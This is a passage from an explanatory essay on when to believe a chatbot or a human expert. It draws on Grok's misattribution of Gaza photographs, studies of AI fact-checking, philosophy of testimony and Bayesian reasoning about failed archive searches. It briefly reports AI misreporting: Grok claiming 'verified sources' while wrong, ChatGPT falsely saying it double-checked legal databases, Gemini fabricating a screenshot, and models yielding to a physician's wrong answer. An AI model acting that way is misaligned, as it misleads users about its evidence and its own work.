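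A better test would give patients contradictory advice from a real doctor and an AI, vary at random which of them was right, and record what the patients did. Researchers would have to stop the AI from changing its answer. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that models told a physician disagrees sometimes adopt the physician's wrong answer, and more readily when the physician is senior. So if a patient tells a chatbot about the doctor's objection, the chatbot may switch to the doctor's answer even if its own was right.

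### Grok and the photographs from Gaza

Disagreements between chatbots and news agencies have happened in public, where others could record them. Users of the social network X can tag Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, beneath any post and ask whether the post is true. Grok's answer appears publicly in the thread.

On 26 July 2025 Abdel Kareem Hana, a photographer for the Associated Press (AP), photographed a girl pleading for food in Gaza City. Newspapers around the world printed the picture on their front pages. The next day an X account posted it with a correct description, and the post drew more than five million views. When users asked Grok about the picture, the chatbot replied that it showed a girl from the Yazidi minority fleeing the Islamic State in Iraq in August 2014.

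Grok gave detailed answers. *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* (Dirga, 2025) quotes one that credited the picture to Rodi Said of Reuters and dated it 11 August. Another cited "Reuters and multiple fact-checks" and described the account's misattribution as in line with propaganda tactics. A third, quoted by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle in DW's *Fact check* (2025), gave the date as 10 August. Said did photograph Yazidi refugees in 2014, but Dirga's colleagues at the Australian news agency AAP found no matching picture of his. The false caption was built from true elements, much like an invented journal article that carries a real scholar's name.

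Users repeated the answer on X and Facebook, often citing Grok as evidence. DW found many people using the answer to argue that hunger in Gaza was less severe than reported. On 28 July, after other users objected, Grok replied that the photograph was genuine and named Hana as the photographer. About thirty hours later, it was again identifying the girl as a Yazidi in Iraq.

Much the same happened to photographs from Agence France-Presse (AFP). *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) describes a picture that Omar al-Qattaa took for the agency on 2 August of Mariam Dawwas, an emaciated nine-year-old, in her mother's arms. Grok identified her as Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen in 2018. Users accused Aymeric Caron, a left-wing French lawmaker who had posted the photograph, of spreading disinformation. When challenged, Grok replied, "I base my answers on verified sources."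 It eventually admitted the mistake but repeated it the next day. Grok had also said that an earlier picture by al-Qattaa was from Yemen in 2016, and users accused the newspaper Libération, which had published it, of manipulation.

US senator Bernie Sanders posted AP photographs of another starving child, two-year-old Yazan Abu Ful. Grok also attributed these to Yemen in 2016, and users filled the replies to Sanders with its answer. In *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot*, Atkinson (2025) found that the claim had spread to Facebook.

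A correction in one thread did not prevent the same error in the next because, as technology ethics researcher Louis de Diesbach told AFP, correcting a chatbot in conversation does not retrain the model behind it. It is less clear why Grok made the error. Adam Berry, an AI expert at the University of Technology Sydney, told AAP that it might have to do with Grok's published instructions, under which it was to assume that media viewpoints on controversial questions are biased. But when AFP tried Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, it also placed Mariam in Yemen, although Mistral had trained it partly on AFP's articles. Grok's instructions cannot explain Le Chat's error. Pictures of Yemen's famine had been online for years, whereas Mariam's was a few days old, so both models may have matched her to an older image that looked similar.

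### How far the accusations went

These cases give better evidence of accusations against a news organisation than any librarian's account gives of accusations against a library. Users said publicly that Libération had manipulated its readers. Unlike at the reference desk, the agency's caption came first and the chatbot then contradicted it.

None of the reports shows how many accusers there were or what they believed beforehand. Someone who already thought the press was exaggerating the hunger in Gaza could have cited Grok's answer as support without having been persuaded by it. The reports also do not show how many users kept siding with the AI after the agencies replied.

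News agencies are in a stronger position than archivists here because they can produce evidence that a photograph is genuine. AP had a set of eleven pictures from the same community kitchen, and another of its photographs showed the girl from a different angle. But AFP was defending its own photographer, and AAP is a partner of AP, so a suspicious reader might not accept their word. DW ran its own image search, which led to AP's records of when and where Hana took the picture.

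In October 2025 the American broadcaster MSNBC faced a similar accusation through X's Community Notes, a system in which volunteers, and now some AI programs, write corrections that other users rate. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes how one of these programs drafted a note wrongly claiming that MSNBC's new video of a protest in Boston was from 2017. X never approved the note for display, but screenshots of it spread, Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation. Cruz's post later disappeared, and the program acknowledged its mistake. Correcting the original answer may do little good, partly because screenshots keep circulating without the correction.

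### How often AI fact-checks are right

The photographs became news because Grok was wrong about them, so they are poor evidence of how often it is wrong. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected nearly 1.7 million English-language fact-check requests that people made on X between February and September 2025. The requests went to Grok or to Perplexity, an AI search service with its own X account.

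The researchers gave 100 of the posts to professional fact-checkers. Grok's ratings agreed with theirs 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time, and since professionals often disagree about how to rate a political post, 64% is a better benchmark than 100%. Grok was about ten points below it. Versions of Grok that developers access directly, instead of through the public account on X, agreed with the fact-checkers more often, at a rate not reliably different from that among the fact-checkers themselves.

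The gap may be even smaller. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites updated figures from the same project, based on 188 posts: "Grok-3" agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The label "Grok-3" could refer to the public account or to the developers' version, so these figures and the earlier ones may not describe the same system. Either way, a chatbot can match professionals on average and still be badly wrong about a new photograph, where the question has one right answer and the news agency already knows it.

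Renault and colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans and found that AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when participants knew the fact-check came from Grok, their responses divided along party lines. Knowing it came from Perplexity had no such effect. On X, people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. People apparently respond to a chatbot partly according to whose it is, as they do with newspapers.

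In an earlier experiment, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*) showed people news headlines together with a language model's verdicts. People believed true headlines less when the model wrongly labelled them false, and believed dubious ones more when the model was unsure. Today's models make fewer such mistakes, but we would still expect a reader who sees Grok's answer beneath AP's photograph to believe the photograph less.

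### Weighing good checks against bad ones

An AI check helps only if the chatbot is more likely to be right than the person would be without it. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot is right about a certain kind of post 80% of the time. Following it raises a person's chance of being right by 30 percentage points if they would otherwise guess and be right half the time, but lowers it by 19 points if they would otherwise trust an AP caption that is right 99% of the time. A checker can therefore improve people's beliefs on average and still make them worse when it contradicts a reliable institution.

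Much of what people ask about on X looks more like the first case. Wack and Warren studied 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Of the questioned posts that Grok rated true or false, it rated 51.4% true. If those ratings are roughly right, a user's doubt alone was a poor sign that a post was false. In a sample, Perplexity's verdicts matched about four in five of Grok's. That gives Grok's ratings some support, though two models can make the same error, as Grok and Le Chat did.

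A chatbot can also confirm that something is true, which other systems seldom do. Community Notes displays only notes that call a post misleading, and only 3.3% of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample had a displayed note. Professional fact-checkers publish few verdicts of "true". Someone who doubted Hana's photograph could have got a correct answer from Grok within seconds.

Most wrong answers probably do little damage. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok from the spring of 2025 and found that its replies usually reached small audiences. The errors about Gaza spread because the photographs were already famous and users copied the answers elsewhere. Many people also asked Grok the same question and got similar wrong answers, so it misled more people than a librarian would by misdating a photograph for one patron.

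AI checks could also do harm by displacing human ones. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, cites a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou which found that people wrote and rated fewer Community Notes in the three months after Grok joined X than expected from earlier trends. Other changes at X might explain some of the decline. Indicator says Grok may be right more often than wrong at scale, but advises against relying on it for a single verdict about fast-moving news or pictures of a conflict. Yet current events are among the subjects people most often ask Grok to check.

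Only 30% of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren examined named a source or gave a link. Most of the rest referred vaguely to reports or searches. A named source gives a reader who doubts the answer something to look up, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. Grok wrongly credited the girl's picture to a real Reuters photographer.

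## What reason there is to believe a chatbot or an expert

People can check only a little of what they believe. They learn dates of birth, the causes of wars and the side effects of medicines through *testimony*, which means being told that something is so. Most philosophers agree that people gain knowledge this way and, as Gelfert (2018) observes in *Testimony*, argue mainly about how and when. Their disagreement matters to a patron who reads in a chatbot's answer that a file exists and then hears from an archivist that it doesn't.

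### Reductionism and anti-reductionism

*Reductionists* think that a hearer needs positive reasons to consider a speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not themselves rest on testimony. On this view, a woman may believe her friend's announcement of a new puppy because she remembers visiting after earlier announcements and meeting the puppy each time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces the position to David Hume. *Anti-reductionists*, following Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, think that a hearer may believe a speaker unless something counts against the speaker or the claim.

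Reductionism seems too strict, because a three-year-old and a traveller asking for directions both seem entitled to believe what they hear. The child has not checked enough of her parents' statements to have good grounds for trusting them, and the traveller knows nothing about the passer-by who directs him to his hotel. But anti-reductionism lets a reader believe an anonymous blogger merely because she has no particular reason to doubt him, which seems too lenient. Some philosophers combine the two views, for instance by requiring adults, but not small children, to have positive reasons for believing what they are told.

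Reductionists also disagree about what a hearer needs reasons to believe. *Global* reductionists want evidence that testimony in general is reliable, while *local* reductionists want evidence that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. Elizabeth Fricker, a local reductionist, objects that testimony is too varied for the global version to make sense. Someone's friends may be excellent sources on the music they like and poor ones on politics, so a hearer learns very little from how reliable they are on average.

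A local reductionist holds that a user may believe a chatbot's reference only with reason to think the chatbot is reliable about references of that kind. Someone who has asked for twenty archive files and received nineteen has such a reason, while someone who has only asked for recipes does not. A global reductionist could not simply extend the good record of human speakers to chatbots, because that record is evidence about people.

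An anti-reductionist can be more generous. If a chatbot's answers count as testimony, a user with no reason to doubt them can reasonably believe that an invented reference is real. But many users now know that chatbots invent references, which gives them a reason for doubt. This defense best fits people like the patrons Eddie Kristan described, who didn't know that AI had written the reading list in their newspaper.

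### Whether a chatbot testifies

The anti-reductionist's default covers only testimony, and philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot gives any. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) collects three common reasons for saying it does not: a chatbot has no intention to inform anyone, nobody can hold it to standards of rationality and responsibility, and people can rely on it but cannot trust it in the full sense, which requires someone who could betray that trust. Fricker calls recorded train announcements "fake testimony" for similar reasons, although she accepts that passengers can learn from them when the next train leaves.

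Freiman thinks these theories were built around humans and proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony". It covers output that states something, reaches the hearer without another person's direct involvement, and strikes the hearer much as a human's words would. People's ordinary behaviour fits this category well. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) points out that people argue with chatbots, get annoyed when chatbots are evasive, and cite them in discussions, as they would with an informant.

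One objection to this view is that a chatbot intends nothing. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) sets out a possible reply. For passing on knowledge, it may matter only that some stored information reliably causes the sentence, whether or not that information is a belief or anyone intends to share it. This is plausible when a chatbot names the capital of France. But even if chatbots can testify in this thinner sense, an invented reference fails the condition, because the model has no stored information about the document to pass on.

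On another view, a chatbot's output is something like a thermometer reading. People believe a thermometer because its readings have matched the temperature, not because they think it is sincere, and they could believe a chatbot on the same basis. The philosopher Robert Brandom gives the example of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, even though the parrot has described nothing.

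But a thermometer measures one quantity over a range its maker has tested, whereas a chatbot produces sentences about everything. Magnus (2025) argues in *On trusting chatbots* that no single figure for a chatbot's reliability would mean much, because accuracy varies with the product, the topic and the wording of the question, and developers keep changing the model. Researchers can measure accuracy on a particular kind of question, as they have for web addresses and for fact-checks on X, but a patron who asks about one unpublished letter has no such measurement. Freiman adds that people treat a thermometer's reading as a sign and infer something from it, whereas a chatbot gives them a ready-made statement. That may explain why people who would never rely on a thermometer outside its range will accept a chatbot's answer on any subject.

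Sparrow and Flenady (2025) take a harder line in *The Testimony Gap*. Drawing on Brandom, they argue that to assert something is to become answerable for it. An archivist who wrongly denies that a file exists may have to explain herself to the patron, apologise and put up with her colleagues' lower opinion of her. Nobody can demand this of a machine, so no one is answerable for its words, which in themselves provide "no reason for belief or action". They become a reason only when a suitably placed person vouches for the machine. Usually somebody has already done so, so people rarely notice the gap.

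This account identifies a real difference between the two sources, because the archivist may have to answer for a mistake and so has a motive to be careful. But it goes too far as a claim about evidence. A thermometer cannot answer for its errors either, and its reading is still a reason to put on a coat. Sparrow and Flenady accept that someone may come to rely on a machine after watching its outputs over time, but they hold that person responsible for doing so. That seems right, though the person could rely on the outputs responsibly only if those outputs were evidence.

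In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) take a middle position. Drawing on how children come to make assertions, they conclude that chatbots are "proto-assertors", which do something short of full assertion. The choice of label mostly affects what a user may believe before anyone has contradicted the chatbot. Once the archivist has contradicted it, a default of believing what one is told no longer helps, because the patron cannot believe both.

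### Choosing between two experts

The standard treatment of this predicament is the philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001), in which a novice hears two people who claim to be experts contradict each other on a question he cannot judge for himself. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a large stock of true beliefs about a subject, far more than most people have, and the skill to use them to answer new questions. Someone with a reputation as an expert may lack both.

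An expert in this sense is one kind of *epistemic authority*, a source that a person has reason to believe because its information, abilities or circumstances put it in a better position to know. Circumstances can matter more than ability. Goldman imagines a person sitting in a parked car with closed eyes while somebody nearby describes the passing traffic. The listener can reasonably believe the descriptions until seeing that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

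Suppose a chatbot tells a patron of a county archive about a factory inspector's letter from 1923 and gives a box number there. The archivist replies that the archive has no such letter. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between two experts, and the patron can try each one.

**The arguments each side gives.** A novice can seldom follow an expert's reasoning well enough to judge it, but he can sometimes notice that one side keeps answering the other's points and never gets a reply. Goldman counts this as a modest sign of greater expertise. He is warier of speed and polish, which chatbots have and which a well-coached witness can have without knowing much. Magnus argues that among people, writing like a physicist usually goes with knowing some physics, and that language models break this connection. The archivist's reasons are duller, but the patron can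 check some of them. She might explain that the box holds papers from the 1950s, or that the archive never used that form of number, and the patron could confirm either in the online catalogue.

**Agreement from other experts.** The patron might put the same question to a second chatbot, which also produces the letter. Whether this should impress him depends on how independent the two are. Write H for the claim that the letter exists. The evidence from the first chatbot is the ratio

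P(first reports H | H is true) ÷ P(first reports H | H is false).

A second report multiplies this by

P(second reports H | first reports H, and H is true) ÷ P(second reports H | first reports H, and H is false).

If the second chatbot would repeat the claim 80% of the time whether or not the letter exists, that factor is 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1, and its agreement is no evidence that the letter exists. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector" and compares it to a guru's followers. Two language models that learned from much of the same text may come close to this, as when Grok and Le Chat both wrongly placed a girl from Gaza in Yemen. Archivists can also do this, since a second archivist who consults the same catalogue will repeat any mistake in it, but one who opens the box could discover that the first was wrong.

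**Credentials and other people's assessments.** Goldman treats a degree or a professional post as a summary of what other experts think of someone. The archivist's post shows that an employer judged her able to find things in this archive. A chatbot's closest equivalent is a test score, and a high score in mathematics or medicine shows little about whether it can find a letter in a county archive.

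**Interests and biases.** If only one of two speakers has a reason to mislead, a novice should prefer the other. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations but only 5% of those funded by drug companies. A chatbot can be biased without a motive to lie, so the patron should not trust it over the archivist just because it has no reputation to protect and no interest in a factory inspector. Developers want satisfied customers, and training tends to reward guessing, so a chatbot leans towards producing a reference. The archivist may lean the other way if she is busy. To suspect her of anything worse, the patron would need evidence about her or her archive, such as a history of withholding related papers, because almost anyone could have a motive to mislead.

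Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice can get. He argues that novices can check past answers they couldn't judge at first, because questions become easier with time. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to tell. Likewise, it is hard to know whether an archive box contains a letter until somebody opens the box. A patron who has requested documents before can therefore count how many of the chatbot's references led to a document, and how often the archivist missed one that later turned up.

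Most patrons will not have kept such a count, and Goldman admits that novices often have little to go on. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* also holds that a novice has poor prospects of settling the disputed question himself but, as its title suggests, argues that philosophers should give up the problem. Goldman's hardest cases involve two scientists who have seen the same data and draw different conclusions. The patron's case is easier because it is closer to a dispute between two supposed eyewitnesses, where a juror can ask who was at the scene. A patron needs no training to ask whether the chatbot or the archivist has looked in the archive.

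### The argument for siding with the chatbot

A patron who keeps believing in the letter need not be confused or paranoid. He could defend himself like this:

1. The chatbot has usually been right.
2. A usually reliable source deserves belief.
3. The archivist's denial is only one voice against another.
4. So he may go on believing that the letter exists.

The first premise is often true, but the patron may have less evidence for it than he thinks. He knows the chatbot was right only in cases where he found out the correct answer, and these will mostly have been everyday matters. He remembers a wrong answer the same way as a correct one if it sounded right and never caused trouble. The students who received no feedback in the experiments on reliance were in this position.

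He also needs to specify which chatbot he means, because their accuracy can differ widely. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents with web access the same 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. The best, GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 and the weakest, GLM 5.3, solved 21. A person who has come to trust one product can't assume that another, perhaps a free one inside a search engine, is as accurate.

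The argument fails mainly at its second premise. That premise is true of a source that is reliable on the kind of question at issue, but the patron's evidence is about questions in general. Suppose he has asked a chatbot 960 questions about common matters and 40 for obscure archival references, and it got 99% of the first group and 25% of the second right. Its overall score is (950 + 10) ÷ 1,000, or 96%. The patron is correct that the chatbot is nearly always right, but three out of four of its archival references are wrong.

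Accuracy could plausibly fall this steeply, since an unpublished letter may never have appeared in the model's training text. Fricker's complaint about global reductionism applies here too. An anti-reductionist who knows that chatbots are weak on obscure references must make the same distinction, since this knowledge gives him a reason to doubt only those answers.

If general reliability were enough reason to believe a source, as the patron assumes, he would also have to believe the archivist, since archivists are usually right about what their archives hold. He would then have to believe both that the letter exists and that it doesn't.

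The third premise, that the two sources cancel out and leave him free to choose, treats the archivist's denial as a bare opinion. But she has searched the inventories and perhaps the box, while the chatbot may have generated the box number without consulting any record of the archive. How much her failed search shows depends on how likely it was to find the letter if the letter were there, which may not be very likely in a badly catalogued collection. Even a weak search, though, gives more information about this archive than a reference produced without any search, which gives almost none.

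A chatbot with web access may have actually searched for the letter, and the patron can ask for the page it used. If the link opens the archive's own catalogue and the entry describes a letter from 1923, he has good reason to go back and tell the archivist she missed something. He is then relying more on the catalogue than on the chatbot, and the archivist can open the same page.

Without anything of that kind, the patron may still reasonably think the letter could exist. Documents do turn up in the wrong box, and he may ask for another search or try a neighbouring archive. But the chatbot's general record doesn't justify continuing to believe, after the archivist's reply, that the letter is there.

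### Whether to believe the expert every time

Even before chatbots existed, philosophers doubted that people should always believe human experts. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts suffer from much the same cognitive biases as novices, and cites evidence that their judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance. This is a serious problem for people who forecast or give opinions for a living, but less so for an archivist reporting the contents of a box they have opened.

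In some newer cases, experts made mistakes in their own fields and an AI got the answer right. Chandra and colleagues collected physics problems and their solutions from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. At first, GPT-6 Astra seemed to have failed several more problems than it actually had. The researchers went back to the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. The corrected solutions all agreed with Astra's. Anyone who had followed the rule of believing the expert over the AI would have believed the wrong answer in each of these cases.

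An official answer that disagrees with an AI's can be poor evidence that the AI is wrong, because answer keys and grading can also contain errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examined 100 questions from PHYBench, a set of school, undergraduate and Olympiad problems. After up to five attempts at each question, 56 still counted as failures. The audit attributed 3 of these to the model, 13 to faults in the benchmark and 40 to grading that had rejected correct answers. With the faulty questions removed and the grading repaired, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 26.5% to 90.2%.

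A larger example is the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, which about 100 mathematicians proved in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The work exposed many small mistakes in the published articles, such as misprints and missing conditions, and 34 noteworthy departures from the published record.

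The most substantial flaw was in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) reports the flaw and explains that the formalization took another route. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) states that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. The experts had made a mistake that their colleagues overlooked, but a layperson who took their word for the classification would still have believed something true. This case is a stronger reason to doubt individual steps of an expert's argument than to doubt its conclusion.

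These results also make it hard to accept Magnus's claim that a chatbot is "just not the sort of thing which could be an authority". He argues that a language model models discourse but not the world the discourse is about. Whether or not GPT-6 Astra has a model of the world, it solves new physics problems about as well as the specialists do, and it solved 46 of the 50 even without web search. If a source's authority depends on how likely it is to be right, Astra has some authority about calculations in physics. Like the archivist's authority, Astra's is limited to its subject, so it doesn't extend to the contents of a county archive.

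The rule "always believe the expert" is therefore false, though a person who followed it in an archive would seldom go wrong. The physicists gave up their answers because they rechecked their own calculations and found the errors, not because the AI sounded confident or had a good record. A patron who cites their case to support the chatbot's letter would need to give the archivist something she could check in the same way.

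### Why a proof is easier to trust than a citation

A proof contains the evidence for its conclusion. If each step follows from the ones before, the theorem is true, no matter who or what wrote the proof. When an AI writes a proof in Lean and the computer accepts it, nobody needs to trust the AI. A citation only points to evidence somewhere else. If nothing is there, the reader's only reason to believe the claim is the reliability of the person or AI that supplied the citation.

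Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's guide to such claims, explains that even when a proof has been checked, somebody must make sure that the statement in the code is the one the author advertises. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number of at least 3. A natural way of writing this in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would still accept the statement as meaningful, but would reject any attempted proof of it.

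Of about 290 OpenAI theorems released with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the full conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might well assume it did. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's formal proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. The computer's check therefore establishes the formal theorem, but not that the accompanying text is correct.

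A layperson can do none of this checking and has to take the word of people who can each run the code on their own machines and read the statement for themselves. In Goldman's terms, their agreement counts because each of them could have found a fault that the others missed. Checking may take effort. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to make any claim about the proof until the company had lent him a bigger computer and he had seen the code run.

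A patron can check a citation to a published book fairly independently, since finding a single copy anywhere shows that the book exists. With an unpublished letter, often only the archive's staff can open the box, so the patron has to rely on the people he is inclined to doubt. Questioning the chatbot further doesn't give him an independent check, because its later answers come from the same source as the first. The screenshot Gemini produced for Lyn James looked like independent evidence but was also fabricated.

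In 2023, a judge fined two American lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Magnus recounts that one of them had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real. It answered that it had double-checked and that the cases were in the legal databases, which it could not consult.

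## What it shows when an expert cannot find the record

When an archivist tells a patron that a letter does not exist, she usually means that she looked for it and did not find it. The patron may answer that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, gave the same answer in 2002 when UN inspectors had not found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and none turned up after the invasion either.

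Stephens (2011) argues in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is usually false when somebody has looked. A lack of tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear has visited lately, because a bear would probably have left some. But someone who stays indoors sees no tracks whether or not a bear came, so they learn nothing from seeing none. *Evidence of absence* therefore means a failed search that would probably have found the thing if it existed.

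### "I would have heard about it by now"

In *Relying on others*, the philosopher Sanford Goldberg (2010) examines an everyday form of this reasoning: "If that were true I would have heard about it by now." Someone who has had the radio on all morning can know that no world war has broken out, even though no newsreader has said so. The reasoning works only if somebody regularly finds out about such events and reports them reliably, enough time has passed for a report to appear, and the listener would have come across it.

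Published books mostly meet these conditions. Publishers advertise them, reviewers write about them, and libraries around the world enter their copies in shared catalogues. A librarian who finds no trace of a ten-year-old novel by a famous writer can be nearly certain it does not exist, even if she knows little about the writer. Emilia Marcyk, the Michigan librarian, reasons this way when she tells a patron that a suspect article is not where she would expect to find it.

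The argument fails for obscure matters, as Levy (2026) points out in *Social Epistemic Warrant?* He imagines a video claiming that the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini happened around 2500 BCE, roughly nine centuries earlier than the accepted date. Levy says he could not dismiss the video by reasoning that he would have heard about a new date, because the media would not rush to report that experts had changed their minds. A factory inspector's letter from 1923 is more obscure still. Nobody has the job of announcing that it exists, and possibly nobody has read it since a clerk filed it. Until she searches, even an archivist can infer very little from never having heard of it.

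Levy replies to Hrishikesh Joshi, who argues that laypeople can trust experts only if experts publicly answer even poor objections. Levy answers that people who cannot tell a poor objection from a good one cannot judge the replies either. They can still reasonably think that a good objection would have changed the experts' minds, and that they would have heard about it if the subject mattered to the public. By the same reasoning, a librarian does not have to refute every theory about where a missing novel might be. If the novel existed, booksellers and reviewers would probably have noticed that it was not in the catalogues.

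Levy concedes that this reassurance is only as reliable as the sources behind it. Someone who uses it to dismiss objections may feel equally sure whether the science is good and the objections bad, or the reverse. Similarly, a patron can't tell whether a catalogue is complete just by thinking about it, though the librarian at least uses it every day and has seen how often it misses things.

### Searching for a book and searching for a letter

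Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, describes how far a failed search should change someone's mind. In words, how probable a claim is after new evidence depends on how probable it was before, and on how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. It is simplest to state in odds, where a 90% probability is odds of 9 to 1:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

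If an item does not exist, the chance that a search for it fails is 1. A failed search therefore multiplies the odds that the item exists by the chance that the search would have missed an existing item.

Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that 1,000 users each ask for a book they are 90% sure exists, and that 900 of the books do exist. A search that finds 99% of existing books will miss 9 of them, and it will also fail for the 100 books that don't exist. Only 9 of these 109 failed searches are for real books, so a user whose search fails should now be about 8% sure that the book exists.

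Now suppose the users want archive files, and a search finds only 70% of the files that exist. The archivist will miss 270 real files and also find nothing for the 100 invented ones. Of the 370 users who leave without a file, 270 were right that it existed, so each should still be 73% sure that theirs does. The archivist's failure to find a file is therefore much weaker evidence against it than the librarian's, even if she worked harder.

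The Library of Virginia's staff have found that it is very hard to prove a unique record doesn't exist. An archive may have described a whole box in one line, so the only way to find a letter is to read everything in the box.

More searches help, provided they do not all rely on the same catalogue. If a second archivist had an independent 70% chance of finding the file if it existed, her failure would lower the user's confidence that it exists from 73% to 45%, and a third failure would lower it to about 20%.

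The user's initial confidence also matters a great deal. A user who knew that only a quarter of a chatbot's archival references were real would start out 25% confident that the record exists, and the same single search would lower that to 9%. Two people can therefore hear the same answer from the same archivist and reasonably reach very different conclusions.

Brewer, a philosopher of science, argues in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* that a missing trace can be evidence even when researchers had not strongly expected to find one. Scientists who study the distant past seldom expect to find much, yet they do argue from what is missing. Under Bayes' rule, if a search would find only one existing file in ten, finding nothing still lowers a user's confidence that the file exists, though only from 90% to 89%.

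Brewer thinks citing missing evidence is justified because it helps researchers investigate *auxiliary hypotheses*, which are further assumptions that let a person keep a belief when evidence seems to contradict it. For example, the archive may have renumbered its boxes in the 1960s, or the inspector's letters may have gone to a different office. Checking such possibilities is a sensible next step if a search leaves the user 73% sure, but probably a waste of time if it leaves them 8% sure.

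### What a detailed citation used to prove

Many users start out too confident because they still assume, as Marcyk could before ChatGPT, that a detailed citation refers to something real. Suppose a librarian in 2019 was 99% sure that a cited item existed. If she then found nothing using a search that finds 99% of existing items, she would still be about 50% sure, and she would have good reason to suspect a misprint and keep looking. If chatbots have since lowered her initial confidence to 50%, the same failed search would leave her about 1% sure.

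Citations were never perfect evidence. According to Gizmodo's *Librarians Aren't Hiding Secret Books From You That Only AI Knows About*, a professor at Middlesex University found in 2017 that at least 400 papers cited "The art of writing a scientific article", which does not exist. The reference was essentially filler text, and the people citing it had probably left it in through carelessness. Because they all repeated the same invented reference, a librarian who had seen it once could recognise it again. Chatbots, however, can invent a new one for every question, and Marcyk told WKAR that their inventions have become harder to spot as they have come to sound more plausible.

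Librarians have seen enough invented references to expect them, but a patron seeing one for the first time may reasonably think that nobody would make up a volume number.

### How a denial can make a cover-up more likely

An item can exist and still fail to reach the reading room. Suppose a user asks an archive for a file that a chatbot described, and there are four possibilities:

- **Fabricated:** the chatbot invented the file.
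- **Findable:** the file exists and is where it should be.
- **Lost:** the file exists, but the staff have no way of finding it.
- **Withheld:** the archive has the file but is keeping it back.

The archivist replies that there is no such file. Assume she always says this except in the "findable" case, where she overlooks the file 1% of the time. The table uses Bayes' rule to show the probability that each of three imaginary users gives to every possibility before and after the denial. Here, trusting the chatbot 95% means thinking the file is 95% likely to exist.

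| Possibility | Trusts the chatbot 95% | Trusts the chatbot 50% | Trusts the chatbot 95% and distrusts the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 5% → 45.9% | 50% → 94.2% | 5% → 32.6% |
| Findable | 90% → 8.3% | 47.4% → 0.9% | 85.5% → 5.6% |
| Lost | 4.5% → 41.3% | 2.4% → 4.5% | 4.5% → 29.3% |
| Withheld | 0.5% → 4.6% | 0.3% → 0.5% | 5% → 32.6% |

A user who trusts the chatbot 95% and has no particular suspicion of the archive starts by giving "withheld" a probability of 0.5%. "Findable" starts at 90%, but the archivist's denial nearly rules it out, and the other three possibilities absorb the probability it loses in proportion to their starting values. "Withheld" therefore rises ninefold, to 4.6%. The user has reasoned correctly but is now more suspicious of an archivist who told the truth.

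The archivist's denial is equally likely whether the record was fabricated or withheld, so "fabricated" remains ten times as likely as "withheld". Suspicion of concealment grew because the user had initially given "fabricated" only a 5% chance. A user who trusts the chatbot 50% already takes fabrication seriously, so the denial is not very surprising and "withheld" ends at only 0.5%.

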